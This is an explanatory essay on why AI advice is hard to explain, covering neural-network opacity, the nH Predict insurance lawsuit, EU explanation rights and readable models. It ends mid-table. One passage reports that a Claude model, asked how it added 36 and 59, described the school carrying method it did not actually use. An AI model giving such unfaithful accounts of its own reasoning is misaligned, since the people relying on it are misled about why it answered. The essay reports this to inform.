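# Explaining why an AI system gave a particular piece of advice

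## Why a system's makers often cannot say why it gave a piece of advice

Doctors, careers advisers, financial planners and lawyers now use artificial intelligence (AI) systems that recommend a treatment, a course, an investment or a legal step for a particular person. When that person asks why, the professional often can't fully explain, and quite often neither can the company that built the system. People call such a system a black box because they can see what goes in and what comes out, but not how it gets from one to the other. Part of the reason is technical, and part is how much companies choose to reveal. A professional who has to answer the question needs to know which of the two applies.

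Lena, an invented client, works in a shop and wants to change career. Her guidance adviser gives her a questionnaire of 40 questions on her schooling, past jobs and preferences. A matching tool uses her answers to score several hundred occupations from 0 to 100, and recommends every occupation that scores 60 or more. Nursing scores 90. Lena had never thought of nursing, and she asks why. The adviser can see her answers and the score, but not how the tool got from one to the other, so the adviser calls the company that sells it. An engineer there truthfully says that nobody at the company knows either.

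### A rule that nobody wrote

Suppose the company had written its rule for nursing by hand. It might give 40 points for wanting to work with people, 30 for a pass in biology, 20 for accepting shift work and 10 for experience of looking after someone. Lena meets every condition but the last, so she scores 90. The adviser can see the reason in the rule and can also tell Lena what would have changed the result. Without biology she would have scored 60, just enough for a recommendation, but without the wish to work with people she would have scored 50 and not been recommended. Someone at the company also decided that biology deserves 30 points, and could defend or withdraw that decision if the adviser objected.

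Lena's tool, by contrast, is a neural network, the type of model behind most current AI systems. It too consists of numbers, but nobody chose them. The network is made of simple units arranged in layers. Each unit multiplies every number it receives by a weight, adds the results and one further number of its own, and passes on the total, or zero if the total is negative. The next layer does the same with the numbers it receives, and a final unit produces the score. The weights and the added numbers are the network's parameters. They start out random, so the scores are worthless at first.

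Training makes them useful. The company gathers, say, the old questionnaires of 50,000 clients who went into nursing, with a note of whether each was still a nurse three years later. A program then repeats four steps:

1. It runs one former client's answers through the network and gets a score.
2. It compares the score with what happened (100 for someone who stayed, 0 for someone who left) and takes the square of the difference as the error.
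3. For every parameter, it works out whether a slightly higher or a slightly lower value would have made the error smaller.
4. It moves every parameter a small step in that direction.

Each round changes every parameter *w* to *w* − η · ∂*E*/∂*w*, where *E* is the error, ∂*E*/∂*w* is how fast the error rises as *w* rises, and η is a step size that the developers set. If training goes well, the scores match the records after millions of rounds, so that roughly nine in ten of the former clients who score about 90 stayed in nursing.

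The developers can explain everything they decided, such as which records to use, what to count as success and how many units to have. None of those decisions was about biology or shift work. Whatever the network does with Lena's biology pass came from the training repetitions. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on the inner workings of neural networks, states, "We specify how models learn, but not what they learn." *The Urgency of Interpretability* (Dario Amodei, 2025) contrasts this with ordinary software. A food delivery app lets a customer tip the driver because a programmer wrote that feature. Training a model is more like growing a plant, where the gardener chooses the species, the water and the trellis but not the exact shape.

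Chatbots are trained the same way, on a far larger scale. Their training records are mostly text, and the error measures how badly the network predicted the next word.

### Having the numbers is not enough

The engineer who took the adviser's call has every parameter on file. A network with 40 inputs, two layers of 100 units and one output has 14,301 of them, which is tiny by current standards. At ten seconds each, a clerk could do the 14,100 multiplications behind Lena's 90 by hand in about 40 hours, but would still not know what about Lena suggested nursing. Repeating the calculation by hand is not practical for the large language models behind chatbots, which perform billions of computations for every word they write.

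A network's size would be less of a problem if each input contributed separately, but the inputs interact. Suppose one unit computes max(0, *a* + *b* − 1), where *a* is 1 for a client who wants to work with people and *b* is 1 for a client with a pass in biology, and the next layer multiplies the result by 40. Lena has both, so the unit adds 40 to her score. Taking away either one removes all 40 points, so the two losses, measured separately, add up to 80, twice what the unit contributed. Even someone who can see all the arithmetic therefore can't give a single correct answer to how much of her score came from biology, whereas in the hand-written rule the answer was 30.

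The unit in that example also has a job that can be described in a sentence, which few units do. Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, recalls that when its researchers began looking inside language models they could read some units at once, but that most were "an incoherent pastiche of many different words and concepts". The researchers call this superposition. A network can hold more concepts than it has units by spreading each concept over many units and using each unit for many concepts. An information sheet from Anthropic compares the units to letters of the alphabet, which carry meaning mainly in combination, but nobody knows how a network's units combine to form concepts. Training does nothing to prevent this mixing, because the four steps above reward only a smaller error. Researchers do have methods for reading a network's activations, the numbers it computes between input and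 output, and these recover part of what is there.

Chatbots also choose their words partly at random. Suppose Lena asks one for career ideas and it has written "You might consider". The network assigns a probability to every possible next word, perhaps 0.5 to "nursing", 0.3 to "teaching" and 0.2 to all the others combined, and the software draws one at random using those probabilities. If Lena asked ten times, she would hear about teaching in roughly three of the answers. The chosen word affects the choice of the next, so the rest of the reply, including its arguments, builds on the draw. If the reply suggests nursing rather than teaching, that is partly because of a random number. Developers can remove the chance by making the software always take the most likely word, but they would still have to look to the parameters to explain why "nursing" was the most likely.

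Developers of the largest models have openly acknowledged this. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) says that "we don't understand how models do most of the things they do". A few weeks later Amodei wrote that nobody can say precisely why a model summarizing a company's accounts picks one word over another, and called this degree of ignorance essentially unprecedented in the history of technology. He also bet that within five to ten years researchers will have a reliable way of diagnosing faults inside even very advanced models. Amodei was arguing for more research of a kind that Anthropic hopes to profit from, but Barez and colleagues, 27 researchers who mostly work at universities, gave much the same account of the present in November 2026. They describe an "interpretability gap" between what models can do and what anyone knows about how they do it, and warn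 that it may widen as models grow.

All of these statements concern very large models. A firm that sells a careers tool with 14,301 parameters has a much easier task, because it could already learn a good deal from outside tests that change Lena's answers and measure how the score changes. An adviser should not accept the chatbot makers' excuse from such a firm.

### Secrecy, skill and scale

Advice can go unexplained for reasons other than an engineer not knowing the answer. Jenna Burrell's 2016 article *How the Machine "Thinks"* separates three sources of opacity. A company or government may keep a system secret to protect it from competitors or from people who would manipulate it. The people the system affects may lack the technical training to read its code. And a model may be so large and complex that even experts cannot understand it, because the way it combines its inputs does not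 match human reasoning.

Lena's adviser could run into all of these in one afternoon. The sales department declines to send the company's study of the tool's accuracy. When the study does arrive, it is full of statistics the adviser never learned. Its author, reached by phone, cannot say how the network treated biology.

Ignacio Cofone, a law professor at Oxford, divides the field in nearly the same way in *The Black Box is Usually a Choice* (2026) and proposes a remedy for each part. An expert can interpret the system for people who lack the training to understand it. When the obstacle is complexity, engineers can still report what data went in, how often the system errs and how they tested it, even if they cannot trace one output to its causes. Cofone considers secrecy the most consequential of the three obstacles, and its remedy is for someone to examine the reason for withholding information.

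Companies usually give one of two reasons for secrecy. The first is that people who know the criteria will game them. Cofone replies that this can happen only if people can change what the system measures, with little effort or expense, and without really improving their standing, and that these conditions are seldom all met. The worry is weaker still for advice, because Lena gains nothing by tricking a tool into recommending work that doesn't suit her. The second reason, trade secrecy, is stronger. Cofone accepts it as often legitimate for consumer products in competitive markets, and it might well cover the parameters of Lena's tool, but it is hard to see how it could cover the tool's error rate.

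### nH Predict

Cofone's main example is nH Predict, a tool used for older Americans recovering from a hospital stay. The company behind it, naviHealth, manages this care for Medicare Advantage plans, the private alternative to federal Medicare insurance. The insurer UnitedHealth has owned naviHealth since 2020. Wendell Potter's *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn't New. Here's Where It Actually Stands* (2026) describes how the tool compares a new patient with a database of about six million others and projects how many days of care the patient should need. *Refusal of Recovery* (2024), a report by the majority staff of the U.S. Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, includes a projection of 16.6 days for a patient who entered a nursing facility in June 2019. According to the patient's lawyer, naviHealth refused further coverage on day 17.

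The projections' role in refusals is disputed. In *Defendants' Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs' Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026), UnitedHealth Group calls nH Predict a care support tool that helps staff plan a patient's discharge and schedule case reviews. The company maintains that only physicians refuse coverage, and that they apply Medicare's criteria without relying on the tool. But Cofone cites an investigation by the health news outlet STAT, which found that managers set staff a target of keeping patients' stays within 1% of the projection. If that is right, a patient can learn rather little from a physician's signature on the refusal about where the number of days came from.

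Simple arithmetic would have done much to help outsiders judge the tool. The Senate subcommittee's staff found that UnitedHealth's insurance arm refused 8.7% of requests for post-acute care (care after a hospital stay) in 2019 and 22.7% in 2022. The public could see only the refusal rate for all kinds of care together, which rose from 7.3% to 7.6%. These figures do not prove that nH Predict caused the increase. They cover requests for approval in advance, the company was introducing several kinds of automation in the same years, and the staff called the data troubling whether software or human discretion was responsible. But the figures show that a large change in refusals for one kind of care could stay hidden for years even though the mathematics was simple.

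Patients' families sued in 2023. According to their complaint, only about 0.2% of patients appealed, but those who did won about 90% of the time. Potter, a former insurance executive who now campaigns against the industry's practices, points out that the 90% covers only the refusals that somebody challenged, so it is not the tool's error rate, though many people have repeated it as one. People with strong cases are presumably more likely to appeal. Even so, a company that lost nine in ten appeals would have had good reason to examine its other refusals.

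In March 2026 a judge of the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota, in *Estate of Gene B. Lokken v. UnitedHealth Group, Inc.* (2026), ordered the company to give the plaintiffs documents on how nH Predict works, what its developers wanted it to do, whether they designed it to replace physicians' decisions, and how the company's internal AI Review Board oversaw it. UnitedHealth had objected that much of the material was irrelevant or too burdensome to produce, but the order records no argument from the company that the tool is too complex to describe. The judge accepted some of the objections and let the company withhold the tool's data, rules and source code, because the remaining contract claims depend on whether the insurer kept its written promise that clinical staff and physicians would make the decisions. Cofone argues that the order proves disclosure need not be all or nothing,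 and the record supports this. Cofone also claims that UnitedHealth resisted because the documents would have revealed what the system was really doing, but this is an inference about motive that the order does not settle.

Gene Lokken, whose estate leads the lawsuit, was 91 when he broke his leg and ankle in 2022, and his insurer stopped paying for his rehabilitation after about 19 days. His family could have learned from published refusal and reversal rates that an appeal was worth making, but not why the payments stopped at 19 days rather than 40. To learn that, they would have needed his own projection, an account of which earlier patients the tool had matched him with, and someone able to interpret both. If the matching were as tangled as the network behind Lena's 90, even complete disclosure would have left part of the question unanswered. Source code would not have answered it either,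 because a trained model's code describes the four steps of training and the arithmetic of the units, while the rule is in the parameters.

Lena's adviser can use the same distinction when phoning the company. The adviser can ask what the tool was trained to predict, whose records it was trained on, and how often it is wrong for people like Lena. The company can answer these questions even if no one understands the network. "It's proprietary" and "it's too complex" are poor replies to a question about error rates.

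### Explanation and justification

When Lena asks why the tool recommends nursing, she may want an explanation or a justification. An explanation here is an account of what caused the system to recommend nursing rather than something else. A justification gives reasons for thinking the recommendation is good, whether or not those reasons helped produce it.

Even in simple addition, an AI system can correctly justify its answer while giving a false explanation of how it reached it. Anthropic's researchers traced how one of their Claude models adds 36 and 59. They found two parallel paths, one that estimates the rough size of the answer and another that determines its last digit, which together yield 95. When someone asks the model how it got the answer, it describes the method children learn at school, carrying the 1. Those steps show that 95 is right, but the model did not use them to reach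 it.

An adviser under pressure can easily do the same thing. "You're good with people, and the hospitals are short of staff" is a sensible case for nursing, but the tool's 40 questions do not cover vacancies, so staff shortages cannot have affected Lena's score. The adviser can fairly offer this as a personal opinion, but if Lena takes it for the tool's reason, she will be misled about why she scored 90.

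A justification can still be strong when no explanation exists. In VentureBeat's *The interpretable AI playbook*, the computer scientist Sayash Kapoor warns against the "fallacy of inscrutability", the belief that nobody can responsibly use or regulate a system without fully understanding how it works inside. In his view, most technologies should be judged by whether they perform reliably in real conditions. If nine in ten former clients with scores near 90 were still nurses after three years, that is evidence for Lena's tool, however little anyone knows about its parameters. But it is weaker evidence in Lena's own case than it looks, because all of those clients had chosen nursing and she had never considered it.

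A good track record also doesn't show what drove the score. Suppose most of the nurses who stayed were women, and the network learned to give extra credit for school subjects that girls took more often than boys. The scores might still be accurate on average, but Lena might have scored 90 in good part because she took needlework. She would probably want to know that before she enrolled, and she couldn't learn it from a list of nursing's merits.

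## What counts as an explanation, for people and in law

If Lena's adviser presses the company to explain her 90, the company will probably send something, perhaps a chart, a list of percentages or the formula itself. Whether that answers her depends on what people want when they ask why, which psychologists and philosophers have studied for decades. In *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, Miller (2017) surveyed more than 250 publications from this research and complained that engineers mostly relied on their own idea of a good explanation instead. Miller argues that the people who know a model best are badly placed to judge what helps a layperson. European law has since adopted a rather similar standard, but it applies only to decisions, and much AI advice never becomes a decision.

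### Why nursing and not teaching?

People who ask why something happened usually want to know why it happened instead of some alternative they have in mind. Miller calls this alternative the foil. Lena's question has at least two possible foils, and they lead to different answers.

The hand-written rule for nursing gives 40 points for wanting to work with people, 30 for biology and 20 for shift work. If she is asking why the tool recommends nursing at all, the answer is her wish to work with people, because it is the only one of the three whose removal, on its own, would change the recommendation.

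But perhaps she means "Why nursing and not teaching?" Suppose the rule for teaching gives 40 points for wanting to work with people, 40 for a degree and 20 for being comfortable in front of a group. Lena has no degree and hates speaking to groups, so she scores 40. Her wish to work with people counts equally towards both jobs, so "because you like people" explains none of the 50-point gap and doesn't answer her question. The answer is her biology pass, the shift work and the degree she doesn't have.

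A foil also makes the adviser's job easier. *Explainable AI* (2017), a shorter paper on the same research, borrows the philosopher Peter Lipton's point that a contrastive answer needs to give only the difference between the two cases. Someone can fully answer "why this and not that?" without knowing every cause of either, which is encouraging for anyone trying to explain a black-box system.

People also want very few causes. A full account of Lena's score would cover all her answers, every parameter, the training records and the company's choice of what to count as success. Miller found that people pick one or two causes and treat those as the explanation, and that cognitive biases affect which ones they pick. An adviser choosing for Lena would be tempted to mention her way with people and leave out her needlework, even if each had added 15 points. Using the foil to choose is fairer, because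 the adviser can then leave out any cause that made no difference between nursing and teaching, even one Lena would like to hear.

According to Miller, people find a statistical generalization unsatisfying as an explanation unless they are also told what causes it. The tool's track record may help Lena decide, but she is unlikely to accept it as an explanation of why the tool gave its advice.

Finally, people explain things in conversation, and they adapt their explanations to what they think the listener already believes. Lena knows that she likes people, but she may not know that hospitals run on shifts or that her willingness to work them affected the advice. A colleague checking the tool for errors would know both and would want a different explanation. It therefore helps if the adviser asks Lena what surprised her before answering, and then lets her ask further questions.

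Miller's findings describe what people ask for and accept, mostly from one another. They don't guarantee that an answer people accept is true.

### Four tests

The need for a true answer, Miller's findings and the reasons people have for asking together give four tests for whatever a company, a chatbot or an adviser offers in reply to "why?":

- Faithful: it reports what actually influenced this output. An account can be plausible, meaning that people find it convincing, and still fail.
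- Understandable: the person who asked can follow it with what they already know.
- Contrastive: it gives the reason for this result and not the alternative the person had in mind.
- Usable: the person can act on it to get a different result, or can use it to object.

The last test draws more on philosophy and law than on psychology. *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (2026) cites the philosopher Kate Vredenburgh, who bases a right to explanation on people's ability to speak up for themselves in an informed way and sees contesting decisions as central to that.

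People can need different information to change a decision than to object to it. Górski (2026), in *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence In Law*, imagines a 55-year-old loan applicant who learns that the lender would have approved someone aged 50 or younger. The applicant can't become younger, but now has a starting point for a complaint about age discrimination. If cancelling a credit card would have been enough, the applicant could easily do that, but would have much less to complain about.

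Making an explanation more faithful often makes it less simple. Suppose an engineer reruns Lena's tool on 1,000 old questionnaires and tries to describe when it recommends nursing. The sentence "It recommends nursing to clients who want to work with people and passed biology" gives the right result for 850 of them. Most of the errors are for clients over 30, for whom biology has no effect and shift work matters instead. Adding that exception makes the description right for 930. Ten more exceptions bring it to 990, but the description then fills a page, and Lena would stop reading halfway through.

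Suppose Lena is 34. The one-sentence version correctly predicts that the tool recommends nursing for her but gives the wrong reason, because at her age the biology pass made no difference. A description can therefore match the tool's results for 85% of clients, including Lena, and still be unfaithful in her case.

The engineer can get round this by describing only Lena's case: "You want to work with people and you accept shifts, and for someone of your age that was enough." Specialists call this a local explanation, while a global explanation describes how the tool works in general. The local explanation is as short as the first sentence, and it is true. It leaves a lot out, but Lena can ask for more, whereas she couldn't tell if a reason was false. She can't assume the explanation also applies to her 22-year-old sister, because it depends on Lena's age.

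### CK's phone contract

European Union law on explanations grew out of data protection. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) lets people obtain the data that organizations hold about them. If an organization has made a fully automated decision about someone, Article 15(1)(h) also entitles that person to "meaningful information about the logic involved". Lawyers argued for years over whether this amounted to a right to an explanation. The Court of Justice of the European Union answered this question in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), a dispute over a phone contract worth 10 euros a month.

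A mobile operator refused to sign or extend a contract with a customer, called CK in the judgment, because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria found her insufficiently creditworthy. CK went to the Austrian data protection authority, which ordered the agency to explain the assessment. The agency challenged the order in court, claiming trade secrecy. It had told CK that it gave certain socio-demographic data about her "equal weighting", which left her unable to see how it had arrived at her score. In October 2019 the Federal Administrative Court ruled that the agency had broken the law.

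That judgment was final, but the City Council of Vienna, which had to enforce it, decided that the agency had already done its duty, although the agency had told CK nothing new since the ruling. CK sued again, and the Vienna court hearing the case appointed an expert. The expert said the agency should disclose CK's data, the formula, the value assigned to each factor and the ranges within which different data get the same value. The expert also wanted CK to see the scores that the same rule had produced in the six months before and after hers, so that she could check the agency's account. The court had reason to want this check, because the score the agency had sent CK showed very good credit standing, yet the operator had refused her a ten-euro contract based on the assessment it received.

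The Vienna court referred the matter to the Court of Justice in Luxembourg, which ruled on 27 February 2025 that Article 15(1)(h) gives people a right to an explanation of both how the automated mechanism works and the result it produced. The agency must describe "the procedure and principles actually applied" to CK's data, concisely and in plain language. The judges based this on the purpose of the right, which is to let people understand the reasons behind an automated decision well enough to use their GDPR rights to give their view of it and contest it.

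For the same reason, handing over the algorithm is not enough. The judges held that neither a complex formula nor a description of every step in the calculation is concise and intelligible enough to count as an explanation, even if it is perfectly faithful. Much of the expert's list would have failed the standard in CK on this ground if the agency had sent it without comment. The judges also said that complicated processing does not release a company from the duty to explain. This is a problem for a company whose engineer truthfully says that nobody knows how the network reached its score.

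The judges also said that, for profiling like this, the Vienna court could find it sufficient for the agency to tell CK how far different data would have changed the result. Computer scientists call this a counterfactual explanation, and a company can produce one by rerunning its model on altered data, even if it can't interpret the parameters. CK might have learned, for example, that she would have got the contract if she had lived at her address for two years longer. Such an explanation is contrastive because it compares the actual result with a different one. But the judges said only that a national court could accept it in a case of this kind, so one counterfactual may not always be enough.

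People can also read too much into a counterfactual. CK might move house less often for two years and then find that the agency had changed its model. *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (2026) proposes that each explanation should come with a plain-language card stating what the reader can and can't conclude from it, and develops one for loan decisions.

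The agency also lost on trade secrets. Austrian law generally denied people access when granting it would compromise a business secret. The Court of Justice found this incompatible with the GDPR. A company that thinks an explanation would reveal a secret must give the information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the interests on both sides and decides how much the person may see. The Minnesota judge in the nH Predict lawsuit struck a similar balance.

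The judgment requires an explanation to be faithful, understandable and usable for objecting, and it accepts that a contrastive one may suffice. Faithfulness is its weak point, because CK can't easily check the explanation she is given. She may verify her personal data, and the agency must explain the difference between the favourable score it sent her and the assessment actually used. But the judges did not adopt the expert's list, and they gave her no general means of testing an explanation. Bauer, Franke and colleagues (2026), in *Institutionalizing explainability in credit scoring*, find the same weakness across the current rules. Explanation techniques often allow several plausible explanations of one result, so a lender can choose the one that suits it. Bauer and colleagues propose an intermediary between lenders and the public to translate the behaviour of secret models into standard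 disclosures.

### Credit, and the AI Act's high-risk systems

People who apply for credit have had a more explicit right since 20 November 2026, under Article 18(8) of the EU's recast Consumer Credit Directive, which member states had to write into national law. According to SmarterArticles' *The Hollow Explanation* (2026), applicants can ask for a clear and comprehensible explanation of the creditworthiness assessment, covering the logic and risks of the automated processing and its significance and effects on the decision. They can also give their own point of view, ask for a person at the lender to step in, and request a review of both the assessment and the decision.

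Górski points out that this right is much easier to trigger than the one CK relied on. The GDPR's rules on automated decisions cover only decisions based "solely" on automated processing, but the directive applies whenever such processing is "involved" in the assessment. The applicant therefore keeps the right to an explanation even if a loan officer looks at the score and then makes their own decision.

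Article 86 of the EU's AI Act gives people a right to an explanation of certain decisions that an organization bases on output from a high-risk AI system. The system must be listed in the Act's Annex III, which includes systems for recruitment, judging creditworthiness, and pricing life and health insurance. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects, and the person must consider that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. They can then ask the organization for "clear and meaningful explanations" of what part the AI system played in the decision-making procedure, and of what the decision mainly consisted of.

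This wording covers the procedure more than the model. An employer might reply that a tool ranked the applicants, a manager interviewed the top ten and this applicant came fourteenth. It is unclear whether the applicant is also entitled to learn why the tool ranked them fourteenth. The provision does not apply where other EU law already provides the right, so Górski concludes that people refused credit must rely on the directive.

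Article 86 places the duty to explain on the deployer, the organization that uses the system, and not on the company that developed it. Piernot, in *Who is responsible when the AI is wrong?*, warns that the organization with this duty often doesn't hold the evidence it needs. An employer or insurer would be wise to secure access to that evidence in its contract with the supplier, before anyone asks for an explanation.

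Article 86 appears to have applied since 2 August 2026, the AI Act's general date of application. Days before that date, an amendment called the Digital Omnibus on AI postponed rules for Annex III systems to 2 December 2027. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, a law firm's summary, gives the later date for such systems in general. But SRD Rechtsanwälte's *Digital Omnibus AI* specifies that the postponed requirements are those in Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III, and Article 86 is in Chapter IX. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline*, the amendment left the general date unchanged except for provisions with dates of their own.

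According to the text, Article 86 has applied since 2 August 2026. A deployer could argue that the right does not yet apply, because it covers only high-risk systems and Article 6, which makes the systems in Annex III high-risk, is in the postponed part of Chapter III. Refusing a request on that basis seems risky, since Article 86 identifies the systems by referring to the list in Annex III, which already exists.

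In the United States, lenders who refuse credit must send a notice with reasons. *Informationally Compressive Anonymization* (2026) traces this duty to the Fair Credit Reporting Act, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B. Regulation B requires specific principal reasons, so "you did not reach the required score" is not enough. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau issued circulars in 2022 and 2023 on how this applies to complex algorithms, but it withdrew dozens of guidance documents in May 2025, so it is worth checking a circular's status before citing it. The duty to give reasons doesn't depend on the circulars. A reason can be specific and still useless, though. The same paper ranks a loan model's inputs by their average contribution across applicants, and the top input is called EXT_SOURCE_3. An applicant given this as the principal reason would learn that a number from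 some outside source had counted against them, and since the ranking is an average, that might not even be true in their case.

### Decisions and advice

The European rights to an explanation all depend on a decision about the person. Lena's tool produced a recommendation, her adviser passed it on, and Lena will make the choice, so nobody has decided anything about her. *Explaining automated decision-making* (Rijo, 2026) sets out the GDPR's three conditions: there must be a decision, a computer must have made it without meaningful human involvement, and it must have legal or similarly significant effects. Lena's case does not meet the first. The AI Act doesn't help her either, because Article 86 applies only when a deployer goes on to make a decision, even though the Act's definition of an AI system includes recommendations as a kind of output (reproduced in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made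 to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026).

A client who accepts or rejects an investment suggestion is in much the same position. A patient may be too, if the doctor weighs the system's recommendation and the patient then chooses the treatment. Ankolekar (2026), in *The Right to Understand in Health Care AI*, argues that EU law does give patients grounds to seek explanations of AI-driven recommendations, but adds that neither the GDPR nor the AI Act specifies what a meaningful explanation requires in a clinic.

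The law can still apply when a person stands between the system and the client. Guidelines from the EU's data protection authorities, which Rijo quotes, require human involvement to be more than "a token review". The Court of Justice held in its SCHUFA judgment of December 2023 that a credit score can itself be an automated decision if the bank or landlord who receives it "draws strongly" on it. Suppose the job centre where Lena's adviser works pays for training only in occupations that score 60 or more. A client who scores 58 for plumbing and gets no funding could argue that the tool made the decision, even if a person signed the letter. STAT reported that staff had a target of staying within 1% of nH Predict's projections. By this test, it would be hard to present them as independent decision-makers.

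Even without a right to an explanation, Lena can use the ordinary right of access. It covers personal data that an organization has generated about her as well as data she supplied, so she can ask for her scores for all of the several hundred occupations. If physiotherapy scored 88 and social work 51, her adviser would have a clue to what sets nursing apart, and Lena would have some occupations to ask about as foils.

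The law differs outside the EU. Since February 2026, UK law has permitted significant automated decisions subject to safeguards, with stricter rules for sensitive data such as health records. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) compares the EU with India and finds that India has no right to an explanation. Requirements for explanations can also come from laws that aren't about AI or data. Fresz, Brajovic and colleagues (2024) derive them from product liability and from fiduciary duties, the obligations of people who must act in someone else's interest. For someone in Lena's position, the adviser's duties are likely to matter more than Article 86.

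### Lawful but useless

Even people who have a right to an explanation may get little from it. According to SmarterArticles, a 2026 systematic review by Benjamin Fresz, Elena Dubovitskaya and Marco Huber found that most of the academic literature meant to connect law with explainable AI fails to do so. If lawyers and engineers have not agreed on what a legally adequate explanation contains, a company can pick the technique that is easiest to run and call its output an explanation.

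Górski calls the result a "regulatory fiction", in which companies formally comply and the customer learns nothing useful. Developers invented the techniques to find faults in their own models. Lawyers in earlier experiments, who were used to facts, evidence and chains of argument, were unsure what to make of passages in which software had marked the words that most influenced its classification. *The explanation dialogues* (State, Bringas Colmenarejo and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar response from legal experts, who found explanations of this kind hard to understand and short of information. These experts were trained readers, so a customer like CK is unlikely to do better.

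Górski proposes requiring a justification as well. A judge must give the facts, the law and an argument from one to the other, and may not simply report that an expert witness thought so. Nobody expects the judge to describe the brain activity behind the verdict. A bank that relies on a credit score should likewise set out the facts of the case and the relevant legal and contractual terms in a form that the customer can respond to.

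This would give customers something to dispute, but it again risks a justification that has nothing to do with the cause. A bank that refused CK because of her address could write an excellent argument about her income. She would then contest the income figures and keep losing contracts because of her address. A justification is therefore useful in addition to a faithful explanation, but dangerous as a substitute. Górski suggests that language models might draft such justifications, and concedes that they can present false information as fact. The words "actually applied" in the Court of Justice's judgment are the best protection against misleading justifications, because they require the company to explain what its system did.

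Other critics doubt that any explanation will be enough. *An Uninterpretable Right* describes the legal rights as reassuring but misleading, because legal reasoning and machine reasoning don't match. *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* (2026) makes a more practical objection. Someone who wants to contest a decision needs evidence that it is wrong, and an accurate account of how the system reached it may not provide any. The paper proposes giving people four things: the data about them that the system used, a chance to add information it lacked, a limited number of attempts at running the model with altered data, and information about predictive multiplicity, meaning that equally accurate models can give different results for the same person.

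The last of these could matter a great deal to Lena. Suppose the company trained ten equally accurate versions of its network, each from a different random start, and only four recommended nursing for her. She would learn more from that than from a perfect account of why her version recommended nursing. The paper acknowledges that answering everyone who submits extra information could be costly. It also suggests that an organization that can't give people enough support to contest a decision should ask whether to automate it at all.

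## Explaining a score or ranking: readable models and outside tests

The company behind Lena's tool trained a neural network when it could have tried a readable model, one simple enough for a person to follow its whole calculation. That choice, made long before Lena asked her question, determined how hard the question would be to answer. Her adviser could have read the answer off a readable model, but someone has to test a neural network from outside.

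### Rudin's case for readable models

In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin (2018) argues that tools for high-stakes decisions should be readable from the start. She says any explanation of a black box must be wrong somewhere, because an explanation that always matched the black box could replace it. An explanation that matches 90% of the time misleads one person in ten, and that person has no way of knowing.

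Rudin's main example is COMPAS, a secret risk score that US courts use in bail and parole decisions. Journalists at ProPublica fitted a simple formula to COMPAS scores, found that race helped to predict them, and claimed that the model depended on race. But age and criminal history are correlated with race in the data, so a formula that includes race can approximate a model that doesn't use it. Rudin thinks it entirely possible that COMPAS does not depend on race except through its correlation with age and criminal history.

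Rudin also calls it a myth that readable models are necessarily less accurate. A program that searched records from Broward County, Florida, found three rules that predict arrests about as well as COMPAS does. They predict an arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three earlier offences, and for anyone with more than three. A clerk could apply them in seconds. COMPAS uses more than 130 factors, so if clerks get one entry in a hundred wrong, more than half of all forms will contain a mistake.

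COMPAS is a black box only because its owner keeps it secret, and Rudin sees no obvious way to make money from three rules that anyone can copy. In *Interprétable plutôt qu’explicable*, Guillaud (2026) cites a similar remark by the journalist Nicolas Kayser-Bril that nobody will pay for a short list of conditions they can apply in their head. Rudin therefore proposed a law against using a black box for certain high-stakes decisions when an equally accurate readable model exists. A weaker version would only require organizations to report how accurate a readable model would have been.

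### The pneumonia model

*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes a large American project from the mid-1990s that trained several kinds of model to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit high-risk patients and treat the others as outpatients. On one set of records, the neural networks scored 0.86 and logistic regression, a simple readable method, scored 0.77. This score is the chance that a model ranks a patient who died above one who survived, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

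A third kind of model, which produced readable rules, had learned from the records that pneumonia patients with asthma were less likely to die than other pneumonia patients. Hospitals usually sent patients with asthma straight to intensive care, and that treatment lowered their death rate. A hospital that used the rule to decide whom to send home would have withheld the intensive care that kept these patients' risk low. Testing the model on more records from the same hospitals would not have exposed the problem, because the patients with asthma in those records had also received intensive care.

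The researchers assumed that the neural networks had learned the asthma pattern too. They could have repaired that fault, for example by removing asthma from the inputs, but they worried about faults they didn't know about. For example, if pregnant women also received extra care, the networks might have learned that pregnancy was protective. Logistic regression had also learned the asthma pattern, but the researchers could see it there and correct it by changing a single number. They chose logistic regression for use on patients, even though the networks were more accurate.

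Caruana and colleagues later trained a newer readable model on the records of 9,847 patients and tested it on another 4,352. The model has one curve for each input, showing how many points each value adds, and a few charts for pairs of inputs that act together. It scored 0.857, slightly better than logistic regression (0.843) and random forests, a common black-box method (0.846). The asthma pattern appeared again, and a doctor could delete it or redraw the curve. The researchers suspected the same fault in the curves for chest pain and chronic lung disease, which also appeared to lower the risk.

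Caruana (2022), in *Friends Dont Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models*, adds that the unrepaired model is correct for an insurer, which wants to forecast deaths under the usual care. It needs repair only when doctors use it to choose treatment. Lena's tool could fail in the same way. If former clients with long-term illnesses stayed in nursing because their employers gave them lighter duties, the network might learn that illness makes people suited to nursing, and the company's accuracy figures would still look fine.

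### How much accuracy readable models lose

When Rudin wrote, the evidence that simple models could predict well from tables of data was fairly encouraging. *General Pitfalls of Model-Agnostic Interpretation Methods for Machine Learning Models* (2020) cites a much older comparison in which simple models often achieved more than 90% of the predictive power of complex ones. Since then, developers have built foundation models for tables, which are large networks trained in advance that can be applied to a new table with little or no further training.

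Erickson, Purucker and colleagues (2025), in *TabArena*, set up a public leaderboard for such predictions, using 51 datasets that they selected by hand from 1,053. Each method gets an Elo rating, as in chess, and a lead of 400 points means that it should win about ten times out of eleven. *TabAbax* (2026) reproduces the ratings as they stood in October 2026:

| Method | Readable? | All 51 datasets | The 13 that ask for a quantity |
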